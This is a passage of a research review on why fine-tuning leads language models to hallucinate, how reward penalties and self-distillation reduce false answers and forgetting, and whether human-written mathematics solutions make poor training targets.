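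The argument can also be put in terms of probabilities. Let h stand for something the writer knew and the model doesn't. A model that imitates the writer as well as it can will give each answer the probability

P(answer | question) = Σ over h of P(h | question) × P(answer | question, h)

Drawing an answer from this formula is the same as guessing a value for h and then writing what a person who knew it would write. Suppose that, given what the model has learned, a film is equally likely to have come out in 1985, 1986, 1987 or 1988, and that the writers of the training answers always looked such dates up. The SFT loss is lowest if the model gives each year 25%. Those probabilities reflect the model's uncertainty accurately, but a user sees only one draw, such as "It came out in 1986", and that draw is wrong three times out of four. The model almost never answers "I'm not sure of the year",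 because the writers had looked it up and so never wrote that.

If the model could answer questions that the writers couldn't, imitating them would instead teach it to answer "I don't know" to those questions. The writers can also be other models. Goldberg warns that a public model trained on the answers of OpenAI's GPT models will make up answers when only the GPT models had learned the facts, and may decline questions that it could have answered but they couldn't. Schulman likewise predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate more.

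Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. The first was that InstructGPT's developers had found fewer hallucinations after SFT than in the base model. But they counted hallucinations on tasks such as summarising a supplied text, which Goldberg's argument doesn't cover. The second was that training which updates the whole network can store the missing fact, as pretraining does, and nobody accuses pretraining of teaching models to lie. However, Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unknown facts slowly, so for several epochs a model is being trained to give answers it hasn't yet stored.

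Pretraining can also teach a model to give false answers. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, pretrained a small network on invented biographies that gave six facts about each person, such as birthplace and employer. For a person missing from the training data, the best possible prediction is the overall frequency of each birthplace or employer. Instead, the model became confident in particular wrong values, starting when it began to learn facts about the people in the training data. SFT on unfamiliar answers may therefore strengthen a tendency already present in the base model. The model was still less confident about unfamiliar people than about those it had seen, so its confidence gave some indication of which people were missing from the training data.

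### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Schulman argued that including examples of admitting ignorance in SFT can teach a model to express uncertainty, question a premise or admit an error, but not when to do so, because the people who write the answers can't see what the model knows. They train the model to withhold knowledge if they write "I don't know" to a question it could have answered, and to guess if they write an answer it doesn't know. Goldberg adds that they could teach the model a rule about a kind of question, such as never answering questions about people, but that this is a poor substitute for recognising its own ignorance.

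*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to unfamiliar questions by fine-tuning Llama2-7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with options A to D. The less probability the base model gave to the right option, the more unfamiliar the question was considered. One model was trained on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. For a second model, the answers to familiar questions were still evenly spread, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were split equally between B and C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions drifted towards 25% for each letter, and the second model's towards 50% for B and 50% for C.

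The SFT loss explains this, because a model that can't identify the right answer can still lower its loss by matching how often each answer occurs among unfamiliar training questions. If half the answers are B and half C, predicting 25% for each of four letters gives an average loss of 1.39 per question (−ln 0.25), while predicting 50% each for B and C lowers it to 0.69. Kang and colleagues call this a blind guess and argue that the model makes such a guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar. If its unfamiliar training examples had detailed, confident answers, it will give detailed, confident answers about unfamiliar people.

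The blind guess also suggests a way to teach abstention, which the team tried on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by asking the base model 12 times and counting the wrong answers. A model fine-tuned on only the true answers gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. For a second model, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". This model said "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar, and still answered most familiar ones correctly. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to random questions, and it abstained about equally often whether or not a question was familiar.

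The third model behaved as Schulman and Goldberg feared, and the second shows how to avoid the problem. Annotators can't see what a model knows, but developers can estimate it by asking the model the same question a dozen times and counting the correct answers. SFT can teach a model when to abstain if developers first find out what it knows, as Gekhman and colleagues also did, so Goldberg's conclusion that developers must use RL for this kind of question is too strong. The resulting labels fit only that model, though, and the method is easiest with short answers. Biographies and other long answers need something as laborious as Recall Rewrite.

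### How a penalty changes the decision to answer

A reward can encourage abstention without anyone measuring the model's knowledge beforehand. Suppose a correct answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average reward for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if this is positive. Rearranging gives

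p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1 the threshold for answering is 50%, and with c = 3 it is 75%. A model with a 60% chance of being right should therefore answer under the first penalty, where it would score 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, but abstain under the second, where answering would score 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than abstaining. Vempala recommends penalising wrong answers in this way in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about theoretical work with researchers at OpenAI. Goldberg had suggested something similar, with a high score for correct answers, a medium-to-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for errors.

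In GRPO, the threshold takes effect through the group average. Suppose c = 1 and, in eight attempts at a question, the model is right once, wrong five times and says "I don't know" twice. The mean reward is −0.5, so an abstention, which scores 0, is better than average, and the update makes it more likely. If the model is instead right five times, wrong once and abstains twice, the mean is +0.5 and the update makes abstention less likely. The person writing the reward needs to know the correct answers, but doesn't need to know which of them the model knows.

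SFT on correct answers lacks this feedback. Goldberg makes the same point with an argument from learning theory. Even if every example is true, a teacher who only supplies examples can leave out the one that would show the learner that its rule is wrong. A learner that tries its own answers will eventually apply the wrong rule and be corrected.

For the reward to work, the model has to say "I don't know" sometimes, or there is nothing to reinforce, so Goldberg suggests starting with some SFT on abstentions. The model also needs an internal signal of which questions it can answer correctly. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. With c = 1, it scores an average of zero if it answers everything or nothing, but 0.4 per question if it answers only the easy half, which it can do only if it can tell the halves apart. According to The Decoder,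 Schulman thought that models can estimate whether they know an answer, at least for simple questions.

The remaining condition is that abstaining scores better than a wrong answer, and Kang and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. They trained models with RL, giving +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining scored −3 in one version and 0 in the other. On MMLU, a random guess among four options earns an average of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. In the second version, the threshold above which answering scores better than abstaining is a 60% chance of being correct, since c is 1.5 times the reward for a correct answer. As these scores predict, on unfamiliar questions the models in the first version increasingly guessed, while those in the second increasingly abstained. RL therefore doesn't discourage guessing by itself, and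 with a badly chosen reward it teaches models to guess, as SFT on unfamiliar answers does.

Longer texts are harder to score. Schulman noted that a long answer usually mixes true and false statements, and that the reward model OpenAI was using at the time predicted which of two answers was better but not by how much. Kang and colleagues found that reward models, which are also fine-tuned networks, can make blind guesses too. They trained reward models to score biographies and plot summaries, with +2 for every true fact and −3 for every false one. A reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts scored texts on unfamiliar subjects far too high. GPT-3.5 had information that this reward model lacked, so some of the unfamiliar claims in the training data were true and had earned high scores.

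Another reward model was trained on texts written by its own base model. In those texts, unfamiliar claims were mostly false, so it learned to score them low. RL with this more cautious reward model produced far fewer false facts than SFT and at least as many true ones. RL with the other reward model produced about as many true facts but many more false ones. A mismatch between the writer's knowledge and the model's can therefore lead to more false facts in RL too, if the reward model learned from someone else's answers.

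### Damage to facts the model already knew

The habit explanation doesn't account for the most striking result on hallucination, in which a model gave wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly with every prompt. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) recreated that experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* to find out why, counting only errors of this kind as hallucinations.

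They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it reliably knew and 8,000 it didn't know, then tested it on other questions it reliably knew. Within one or two epochs the model had learned the question format, and its accuracy on the test questions peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned nearly all of them. Accuracy didn't fall in a model trained only on known facts. The pattern was the same in two larger models. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model knew less securely. On questions that the small model could answer only with some prompts, it fell from about 64% to 43%.

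The team then tried to teach the model the new facts without losing the old ones, using self-distillation. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format, and kept a frozen copy. Then they trained the model on the full mixture, with an added penalty that grew as its probabilities for each token moved away from the frozen copy's. They also tried updating only some of the parameters. A language model's layers contain attention parts, which carry information between tokens, and feed-forward parts, which process each token separately and seem to store much of the model's factual knowledge.

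| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on untouched known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Full mixture, ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Full mixture, self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Full mixture, feed-forward parts only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Full mixture, attention parts only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Self-distillation cut the loss of accuracy on old facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Freezing the feed-forward parts also protected the old facts, but only because the model learned hardly any new ones. It still learned the question format, so freezing is useful to a developer who wants to change a model's behaviour but not its knowledge. However, Kaplan and colleagues report in an appendix that models with seven and eight billion parameters still forgot facts when all the attention parts were updated, and that updates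 had to be confined to a single attention component. More conventional ways of limiting changes to the parameters left accuracy on the old facts between 80% and 84%.

Ordinary fine-tuning data contains far fewer unknown facts, and training on it did less damage. The team fine-tuned the same small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, and tested it on 229 facts it had known. Ordinary SFT left accuracy 2.6 points (about six questions) below where it had started and 7.4 points below the highest value in any of the runs. Self-distillation left it 3.1 points above the start. These differences are small for a test of that size, but they are in the same direction as those in the main experiment.

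When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their network on biographies of new invented people, it also lost old facts. Its knowledge of the earlier people collapsed within a few hundred updates, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the earlier people only partly helped. Fine-tuning on a selection of the earlier people alone caused no such collapse, so further training was not enough to cause it. The attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse, and a much simpler network without attention behaved the same way, which suggests that the damage was in the feed-forward parts. The timing was different in the Qwen experiment, where the model lost old facts as it learned new ones. Half of the Qwen training data was known facts, which may have protected the other known facts at first.

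### Why similar names do more damage

Kaplan and colleagues found that learning new facts damaged a model's knowledge of old ones much more when the new names resembled real ones. They taught the model which country thousands of made-up places were in. Some places had names pieced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts about the name-like places, the model's score on real places it had known fell by 39 points. With the random identifiers, it fell by between 0 and 4 points at every size from a thousand facts to a million, although the model learned all of them. If new facts pushed out old ones because the network ran out of room, the damage should depend on the number of new facts and not on their subjects. Replacing the countries with made-up ones made little difference, so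 the damage depended on the name of the place and not on the answer.

The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of the name-like places with random tokens. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind was to its representations of real cities. A score of 1 means that two representations point in the same direction.

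| Made-up places | Similarity to real cities | Loss on real places after 10,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two random tokens | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one random token | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

To explain the pattern, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's factual knowledge as an associative memory. Every place has a key, which is the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and the memory links each key to a country. Looking up a place doesn't retrieve just one entry. Every stored fact adds to the score of its own country, in proportion to how similar its key is to the key of the place in question, and the country with the highest score becomes the answer. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it raises the score of Greece for every place with a similar key, including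 Milan:

change in Greece's score for Milan = strength of the update × overlap between the keys of Bergadena and Milan

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Italy leads Greece by 3 points when the model looks up Milan, and that each update has strength 1. Five new Greek places that each have an overlap of 0.7 with Milan raise the score of Greece by 3.5, so the model now places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.05, it would take more than 60 such places. In practice, the new places belong to many countries and their effects partly cancel out, leaving a random disturbance. Its typical size grows with the square root of the product of the number of new facts and their average squared overlap. The model loses a fact when the disturbance exceeds the correct answer's lead, which would explain why the less securely known facts were affected most.

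The account also explains why self-distillation works better than limiting changes to the parameters. Interference changes the scores of competing answers, and self-distillation holds those scores steady. A limit on parameter changes restricts all changes equally, whether or not they affect those scores. In a further experiment, applying the self-distillation penalty to only the 76 most probable tokens at each position was enough, while applying it to 76 random tokens didn't help.

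Taken literally, however, the formula fails across experiments of different sizes. With a similarity of 0.45, a million random identifiers have a total squared overlap of at least 0.45² × 1,000,000, or about 200,000. The total for ten thousand name-like places can't exceed 10,000, because no overlap is greater than 1. The random identifiers should therefore have done much more damage, but the loss was at most 4 points, against 10.3 for the names. Perhaps all keys share a large common part that doesn't affect recall, in which case the real overlap of the random identifiers would be close to zero. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and they acknowledge that their derivation assumes a different answer for every new fact, which isn't true of places and countries. The experiments still give strong evidence that similarity matters.

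### Which errors each explanation covers

Kaplan and colleagues argue that a habit of answering can't have caused the forgetting, because the model practised answering unknown questions equally with both kinds of name. But a string like "Loc_fcfb46ee" is easy to recognise, so the model could have learned to guess only about such strings. Self-distillation provides better evidence, because with it the model learned to answer 93% of the questions it hadn't known, yet lost only 2 points on the old facts. Imitating answers it didn't know is therefore not enough to make the model forget what it knew, and interference explains the forgetting much better.

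The experiment provides little evidence about questions the model never knew. The model had reliably answered every test question before, and the responses it learned didn't include abstaining, so a stronger tendency to guess would not have shown in the results. The evidence about unfamiliar questions comes from Kang and colleagues, whose models responded to them as they had learned to respond to unfamiliar training examples, and from Becker and colleagues.

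After Recall Rewrite, Becker and colleagues' model refused unanswerable questions more often. Refusals rose from 50.7% to 79.1% when an invented word replaced one of the nouns, and from 56.6% to 64.1% when the question had a false premise. The refusals that Recall Rewrite adds to the training data probably don't fully explain the increase, because in the biography tests the same number of refusals had little effect when the other training examples went beyond the model's knowledge. The habit explanation predicts this, but interference between stored facts gives no obvious reason for it.

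The habit explanation is the easier one to extend to false steps in a mathematical solution, because the writer may know the result of a calculation that the model can't do. Suppose a person works out 17 × 24 on scrap paper and writes only "17 × 24 = 408" in the solution. A model that can't do this multiplication in one step can't arrive at 408, but it can learn to state a three-digit number there with confidence. On a new problem, it will write a plausible number and carry on as if it had done the working. The missing knowledge could also be a lemma that the writer considered too obvious to state. If the solution includes "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", it supplies most of what the model was missing.

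Interference requires new facts whose keys resemble those of old ones, but worked solutions to school or competition problems mainly apply operations the model has already met. Interference might matter for solutions full of unfamiliar named theorems or definitions, which could disturb the model's memory of similar ones. Kaplan and colleagues tested only isolated facts, and Becker and colleagues list reasoning-heavy prompts among the settings they did not test. To test the habit explanation directly in mathematics, researchers could train one model on solutions that skip intermediate steps and another on the same solutions with the steps written out, then count the false intermediate results in each model's own solutions.

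## Are human-written solutions poor targets for a model?

People write solutions for other people, who can fill in missing steps and don't need to see failed ideas. For current models, such solutions usually make worse SFT targets than solutions written by other models, and in several experiments training on them made a model weaker. Human authorship itself may not be the cause, because most of the human-written solutions in these experiments were also shorter, less complete or less consistent than the model-written ones.

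Researchers' first objections were practical. *Quiet-STaR* (2024) notes that human-written reasoning is expensive, is off-policy for the model, and offers no clear way to solve problems too hard for the annotators. The remaining objections are about the text itself.

### The search that a solution leaves out

A typical exercise asks for a proof that n⁴ + 4 is never prime when n is a whole number greater than 1. A textbook might answer in two lines:

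> n⁴ + 4 = (n² + 2)² − (2n)² = (n² + 2n + 2)(n² − 2n + 2). Both factors are greater than 1 when n > 1, so n⁴ + 4 is not prime.

The proof is complete, but it doesn't show how anyone would think of the first step. A reasoning trace for the same problem might read:

> I'll try some values. n = 2 gives 20, n = 3 gives 85 and n = 4 gives 260. These are all multiples of 5, so maybe 5 always divides it. But n = 5 gives 629, which isn't a multiple of 5, so that fails. I'll try factoring instead. 85 = 5 × 17 and 629 = 17 × 37, and the factors 5, 17 and 37 are 2² + 1, 4² + 1 and 6² + 1. So perhaps n⁴ + 4 = ((n − 1)² + 1)((n + 1)² + 1). The right side expands to (n² + 2 − 2n)(n² + 2 + 2n) = (n² + 2)² − 4n² = n⁴ + 4, so it works. As a check, n = 4 gives 10 × 26 = 260. Both factors are greater than 1 when n > 1, so n⁴ + 4 is never prime for those n.

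A model that trains on the textbook version has to learn to write "(n² + 2)²" directly after "n⁴ + 4 =", though nothing earlier in the text suggests it. It can do this for a famous identity like this one, which appears many times in pretraining, but it can't rely on memory for an unfamiliar problem. In the trace, each line follows from the lines before it, and the method of trying values and looking for a pattern also works on other problems.

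*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) makes this argument in general terms. For a hard problem, the way a solution comes about is

question → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, answer)

where the z's are the thoughts that led to the solution and the s's are the steps that someone wrote down afterwards. Textbooks and websites print the s's and leave out the z's. The paper's example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns around one point of a finite set until it meets another, which then becomes the pivot, and contestants had to show that some starting line makes every point a pivot infinitely often. The proof takes a few sentences and begins with a line that has about half the points on each side. Only a handful of contestants found it. Many others tried standard tools from geometry and graph theory that led nowhere, and the published solution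 mentions none of these attempts. The reason for the opening choice becomes clear only at the end, so a writer who begins with it must already know the whole argument.

The paper makes an exception for easy problems. In school algebra, counting and basic geometry, a written solution roughly follows the steps a student would take to find the answer. Its evidence is the length of answers to a collection of competition problems. OpenAI's o1 reasoning models wrote about as much as people did on the easiest problems and far more on the hard ones, while older models stayed close to human length throughout. The o1 models were also more accurate, especially on hard problems, but they differed from the older models in many ways besides length.

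### Steps of the wrong size

A solution can also include every idea and still take steps that are too large. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, illustrated this in his 2025 lecture *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*. In his example, Emily buys three apples and two oranges for 13 dollars, the oranges cost 2 dollars each, and the task is to find the price of an apple. He showed four correct solutions. Some set up equations or explained the reasoning in English, and one went almost straight to (13 − 4) / 3 = 3.

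A model can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token. In the shortest solution, the token after the equals sign has to contain the result of the whole calculation. Karpathy warned that a step that is trivial for a person may be "too much of a leap" for a model, and that training on it encourages the model to skip calculations and make mistakes. Other steps that a person spells out may be trivial for the model and waste tokens. He concluded that annotators don't know which solution to put in the training set, because they can't tell which steps are hard for the model. He still considered human solutions useful for initialising a model before RL.

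Emily's problem is too easy for a missing step to do any harm, and in the lecture even a model with two billion parameters kept solving it. Gaps are more serious in advanced solutions, where the missing step is an inference rather than a sum. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) call these gaps didactic shortcuts in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*. One expert solution in their paper uses the fact that an angle is acute without proving it, though a trained reader can supply the proof while reading.

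Karpathy's conclusion is too pessimistic in one respect, because developers can test which steps are too large for the model, even though annotators can't see this. They could cut a solution off before a doubtful step, let the model continue from there twenty times, and count how often it reaches the next line. If it rarely does, the step needs more detail. The same method worked for unfamiliar facts, where developers asked the model each question a dozen times before deciding what to teach it. However, this test would not supply the search that the written solution leaves out.

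### Why improbable text changes a model more

Human-written text also tends to be text that the model itself would not have written, and the SFT loss pushes hardest on improbable tokens. The size of the push follows from how a model computes its probabilities. At each position, the network gives every possible token a score z, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(z of that token) / Σ exp(z of every token)

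The loss at that position is −log p(target). Its slope with respect to each logit is

- for the target token: p(target) − 1
- for any other token: p(that token)

Training moves each logit against the slope of the loss, so the target token's logit gets an upward push of 0.99 if the token had a probability of 0.01, but only 0.1 if it had a probability of 0.9. The downward pushes on all the other tokens' logits add up to the same amount.

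Suppose a human-written solution begins with "Clearly", but the model gave that word a probability of 0.01 and "First" a probability of 0.6. The update pushes "Clearly" up by 0.99 and "First" down by 0.6, although the choice doesn't affect the mathematics. One such push has little effect, and pushes from different solutions partly cancel. But if thousands of solutions share a habit unfamiliar to the model, such as stopping after three lines, the pushes add up and can displace the model's previous way of working.

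But a model learns almost nothing from text it already predicts with near certainty, so improbable tokens aren't bad in themselves. The first token of a valuable new idea may also have a probability of 0.01, and it gets exactly the same push as "Clearly". The argument counts against human-written solutions only if most of their improbable tokens are incidental, and we can't tell from the formula whether they are.

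*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) found that human-written answers were less probable (had higher perplexity) under two open models than answers to the same questions written by language models, including unrelated ones such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Models also learned more from the strongest models' answers than from the human ones. However, the strongest models may have explained their answers better, so the result doesn't show that familiarity caused the improvement.

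### Three kinds of solution to the same problems

Ren and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using the same models that they tested for truthfulness. These had trained on three kinds of solution to the same mathematics problems: human-written solutions from NuminaMath (a public collection of competition problems), long model-written traces, and short versions of those traces with the exploratory thinking removed. The results below are for Qwen3-14B after eight epochs and come from a single run, so the scores for long traces differ slightly from the averages given earlier.

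| Training solutions | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Human-written | 74.8% | 14.0% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Short, model-written | 82.4% | 17.0% | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Long traces | 95.1% | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |

Training on human-written solutions lowered every score in the table. The loss was small in mathematics and large in programming and in following instructions, neither of which the training data covered. The results were similar for the other two models. Qwen3-8B fell from 76.8% to 72.5% on MATH-500 and from 29.1% to 7.9% on LiveCodeBench. InternLM2.5-20B fell from 53.7% to 45.7% on MATH-500 and from 17.6% to 3.9% on LiveCodeBench.

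Qwen3-32B wrote its short solutions after it had already found the answer, so they leave out the search, just as human solutions do. Training on them still improved every score of the 14-billion-parameter model, which means the missing search can't explain why the human-written solutions made the model worse. In mathematics, though, both short sets did much worse than the long traces because they lacked the search. Restoring the deleted thinking raised the AIME score from 17% to 66%.

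The two short sets must differ in some other way. Ren and colleagues suggest that the difference is quality, since many of the human-written solutions left out steps. But the model-written solutions had also passed a check of their final answers and shared one style, so the experiment can't show whether these differences or human authorship itself caused the gap. It does show that a model can learn from solutions written by an unrelated model. Short solutions from Qwen3-32B raised the MATH-500 score of InternLM2.5-20B, which comes from a different developer, to 57.9%, twelve points above its score with the human-written ones.

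### Changing the answers and the wording

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tried to find out which of these differences matters. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT, a Google model, solve the training problems of several benchmarks many times and sorted its solutions by whether the final answer was correct. They then trained smaller base models on the solutions with correct answers, those with wrong answers, or the benchmarks' own human-written solutions. In further runs, they trained on human solutions that Gemma had paraphrased, or on solutions it had written to be flawed throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas.

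The table shows the best MATH-500 score of Gemma-2-2B in each run and the average loss per token at the start of training.

| Training solutions | Accuracy | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 17% | 0.86 |
| Human-written, paraphrased by a model | 20% | – |
| Model-written, correct answers | 23% | 0.57 |
| Model-written, wrong answers | 19% | 0.58 |
| Correct answers, with 25% thoroughly flawed solutions | 18% | 0.55 |
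| Correct answers, with 50% thoroughly flawed solutions | 14% | 0.59 |
| Only thoroughly flawed solutions | 8% | 0.59 |

The losses correspond to typical token probabilities of 42% for human text and 57% for the model's text. The small model reached 17% after training on human solutions, the same as the untrained base model with four worked examples in its prompt.

Training on solutions with wrong answers gave slightly better results than training on correct human ones. The gap was two points, or ten problems, but on GSM8K it was eleven points (40% against 29%) after training on only 594 solutions of each kind. Solutions with wrong answers are often mostly sound. Of ten that the researchers read, six had only minor problems, while four of ten solutions with correct answers had fundamental flaws. One of those four counted the ways to choose a set of school courses by listing overlapping cases,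 and reached the right total by luck.

Correctness still matters when all the solutions have the same author. On the arithmetic game Countdown, which has no human-written solutions, three small models scored between 34% and 38% after training on correct solutions and between 16% and 21% after training on wrong ones. A low starting loss also doesn't guarantee that a solution is worth imitating. In the last row of the table, the thoroughly flawed solutions were as probable under the small model as the good ones, but training on them produced by far the worst result.

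The paraphrasing experiment comes closest to changing only the wording, because the researchers told the larger model to preserve correctness and add no new details. Paraphrasing raised the small model's score by three points and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%, compared with 34% using the larger model's own correct solutions. On a set of short programming tasks, it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 28% to 46%. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the paraphrases helped because they were closer to what the model would write. However, on MATH the paraphrases lowered the model's perplexity only from 4.00 to 3.87, about 3%, which seems too little to explain much of the gain. Perhaps paraphrasing also made the format more uniform or fixed unclear passages. In any case, the human ideas were not the problem, since paraphrasing changed only the text.

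### Training on a model's own solutions

If models learn better from familiar text, they should learn best from their own solutions. *Beyond Human Data* (Google DeepMind, 2023) tested this with a method called ReST-EM. PaLM 2 models sampled 32 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The researchers kept up to ten correct solutions per problem, fine-tuned the original base model on them, and used the improved model to sample a new set. They did the same with programming tasks. The models did substantially better on both kinds of task than after SFT on the human-written solutions. The larger PaLM 2 model reached 41.9% on the MATH test after three rounds.

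Several solutions per problem give a model more to learn from than one, so a fairer comparison used only one per problem. The model was trained on either a human-written solution or one of its own for each of about 5,000 problems it had solved at least once. Its own solutions still gave better results. This is good evidence in favour of model-written solutions for problems the model can sometimes solve. It doesn't show whether the same holds for harder problems, because the remaining third had no model-written solutions to compare.

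The researchers suggest that self-generated solutions work because they are closer to what the model would write, but the smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from several solutions per problem by the larger model than from its own. The larger model had solved more of the problems, and this wider coverage apparently mattered more than any loss of familiarity.

Text that a model generates itself must also be checked, as Becker and colleagues found with factual answers. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the solutions and discard those that fail.

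### When people write down the search

If human solutions fail because they are short and leave out the search, people could write longer ones that include it. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*. Their volunteers, former competitors in mathematics contests who are now students, professors and engineers, solved 50 problems of roughly olympiad difficulty. They wrote down their thinking in great detail and were told not to copy the style of reasoning models.

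The team then revised the solutions three times. The second version divided each solution into labelled phases, including failed approaches introduced by "But wait...". The third added a phase for trying special cases. The fourth put the steps in the order someone might discover them, because the team had noticed that people tend to state a conclusion before their reasons.

For comparison, the researchers took one correct solution to each problem from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, choosing solutions of similar length. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each set and tested it on 256 recent competition problems, with 64 attempts at each. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if the most frequent of the 64 answers is correct.

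| Training data (50 solutions each) | Mean length, in tokens | Pass@1 | Most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces from QwQ | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Human, version 1: detailed thinking | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, version 2: labelled phases, failed approaches | 2,840 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human, version 3: special cases added | 3,088 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human, version 4: order of discovery | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
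| Version 4, edited by a model | 2,591 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Version 4, edited by a model that had seen QwQ traces | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |

The base model, without any fine-tuning, scored 5.4% when its prompt contained 20 of the QwQ traces. It therefore gained nothing measurable from the human-written solutions, although they were long, careful and full of visible search. None of the revisions helped. This is the strongest evidence that human-written targets have problems beyond short length and poor quality.

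Further tests ruled out correct final answers and phrases like "but wait" as explanations for the success of the QwQ traces. Training on traces with wrong final answers gave 21.2%, and training on traces without their ten most common phrases of this kind gave 18.7%. If the phrases do so little in QwQ's own traces, it is not surprising that adding them to human solutions had no effect. Du and colleagues suspect that the human set suffered from having many authors with different styles. The results for the two edited versions fit this suspicion, since scores rose after a single model made the style more uniform, even though one of the edits cut the length by more than half.

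The experiment is too small to show that human-written traces are poor targets in general. Each training run made 50 updates, each on all 50 solutions, so the model trained for 50 epochs. Fifty examples can prompt a model to use a skill it already has but can hardly teach it a new one. QwQ comes from the same developer as the model being trained, so its traces may have been unusually good at bringing out that existing skill. The volunteers also reconstructed their thinking in writing instead of recording it as it happened.

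Solutions written by a model can also be poor targets. Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, write thousands of solutions with instructions to doubt and correct itself. Training on these gave a score of about 12%, well below the score from training on the 50 QwQ traces. A fairer test of human authorship would compare a few thousand solutions by one or two people thinking aloud with traces of equal length and correctness from several models, including some unrelated to the model being trained.

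### Ideas that a model would not find

The best argument for human solutions is that they contain ideas the model would rarely or never find by itself. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much such ideas help. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 64 attempts at each of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. They then repeated the test with the first 80% of a human-written solution in the prompt as a hint, and told the model to work out its own solution. The hint usually left out the final answer.

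The model solved 68.6% of the problems without hints and 70.8% with them. It solved 5.85% of the problems only with hints and 3.61% only without them. Because the attempts are random, some problems would switch between solved and unsolved in any repetition, so the difference of 2.2 points, or about 100 problems, is a better estimate of what the hints contributed. This is a modest gain for such generous hints. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the model could not always follow advanced human arguments and the automatic checker sometimes rejected sound solutions to open-ended problems.

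Training the model directly on the same human-written solutions gave much weaker results than training it on solutions that it wrote with their help.

Mendes and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with harder problems. They collected 417 problems from past AIME competitions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts, together with solutions that volunteers had posted online. SFT on these solutions raised the model's success on the training problems but lowered it on new ones. They then gave a frozen copy of the model each problem with its human solution and had it write out a full solution that filled in the gaps.

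Rewriting solved one problem but created another, because a model that knows where a derivation should end may force it to end there. In one example, the copy derived a result with an irrational part and ignored that part to reach the expected answer. Ordinary SFT on the rewritten solutions taught the model these false justifications too, and the model did worse on new problems.

Mendes and colleagues therefore changed the loss. They used a second frozen copy that saw only a list of the intermediate results from the human solution, without the reasoning between them, and was therefore especially prone to jump from one result to the next. At each token, training moved the model's probabilities towards those of the copy with the full solution and away from those of the copy with the bare list:

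loss = difference from the fully informed copy − γ × difference from the copy with bare results

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. Training with this loss on fewer than a thousand human solutions raised pass@128 by up to 31% on hard mathematics tests. The method also worked for Qwen3 reasoning models trained on 669 olympiad proofs, all written by one coach of the US team. After training, these models needed about half as many tokens to get the same results, which the researchers attribute to the directness of expert solutions. So although brevity makes human solutions hard to imitate, it may also be of some use to models that already reason at length.

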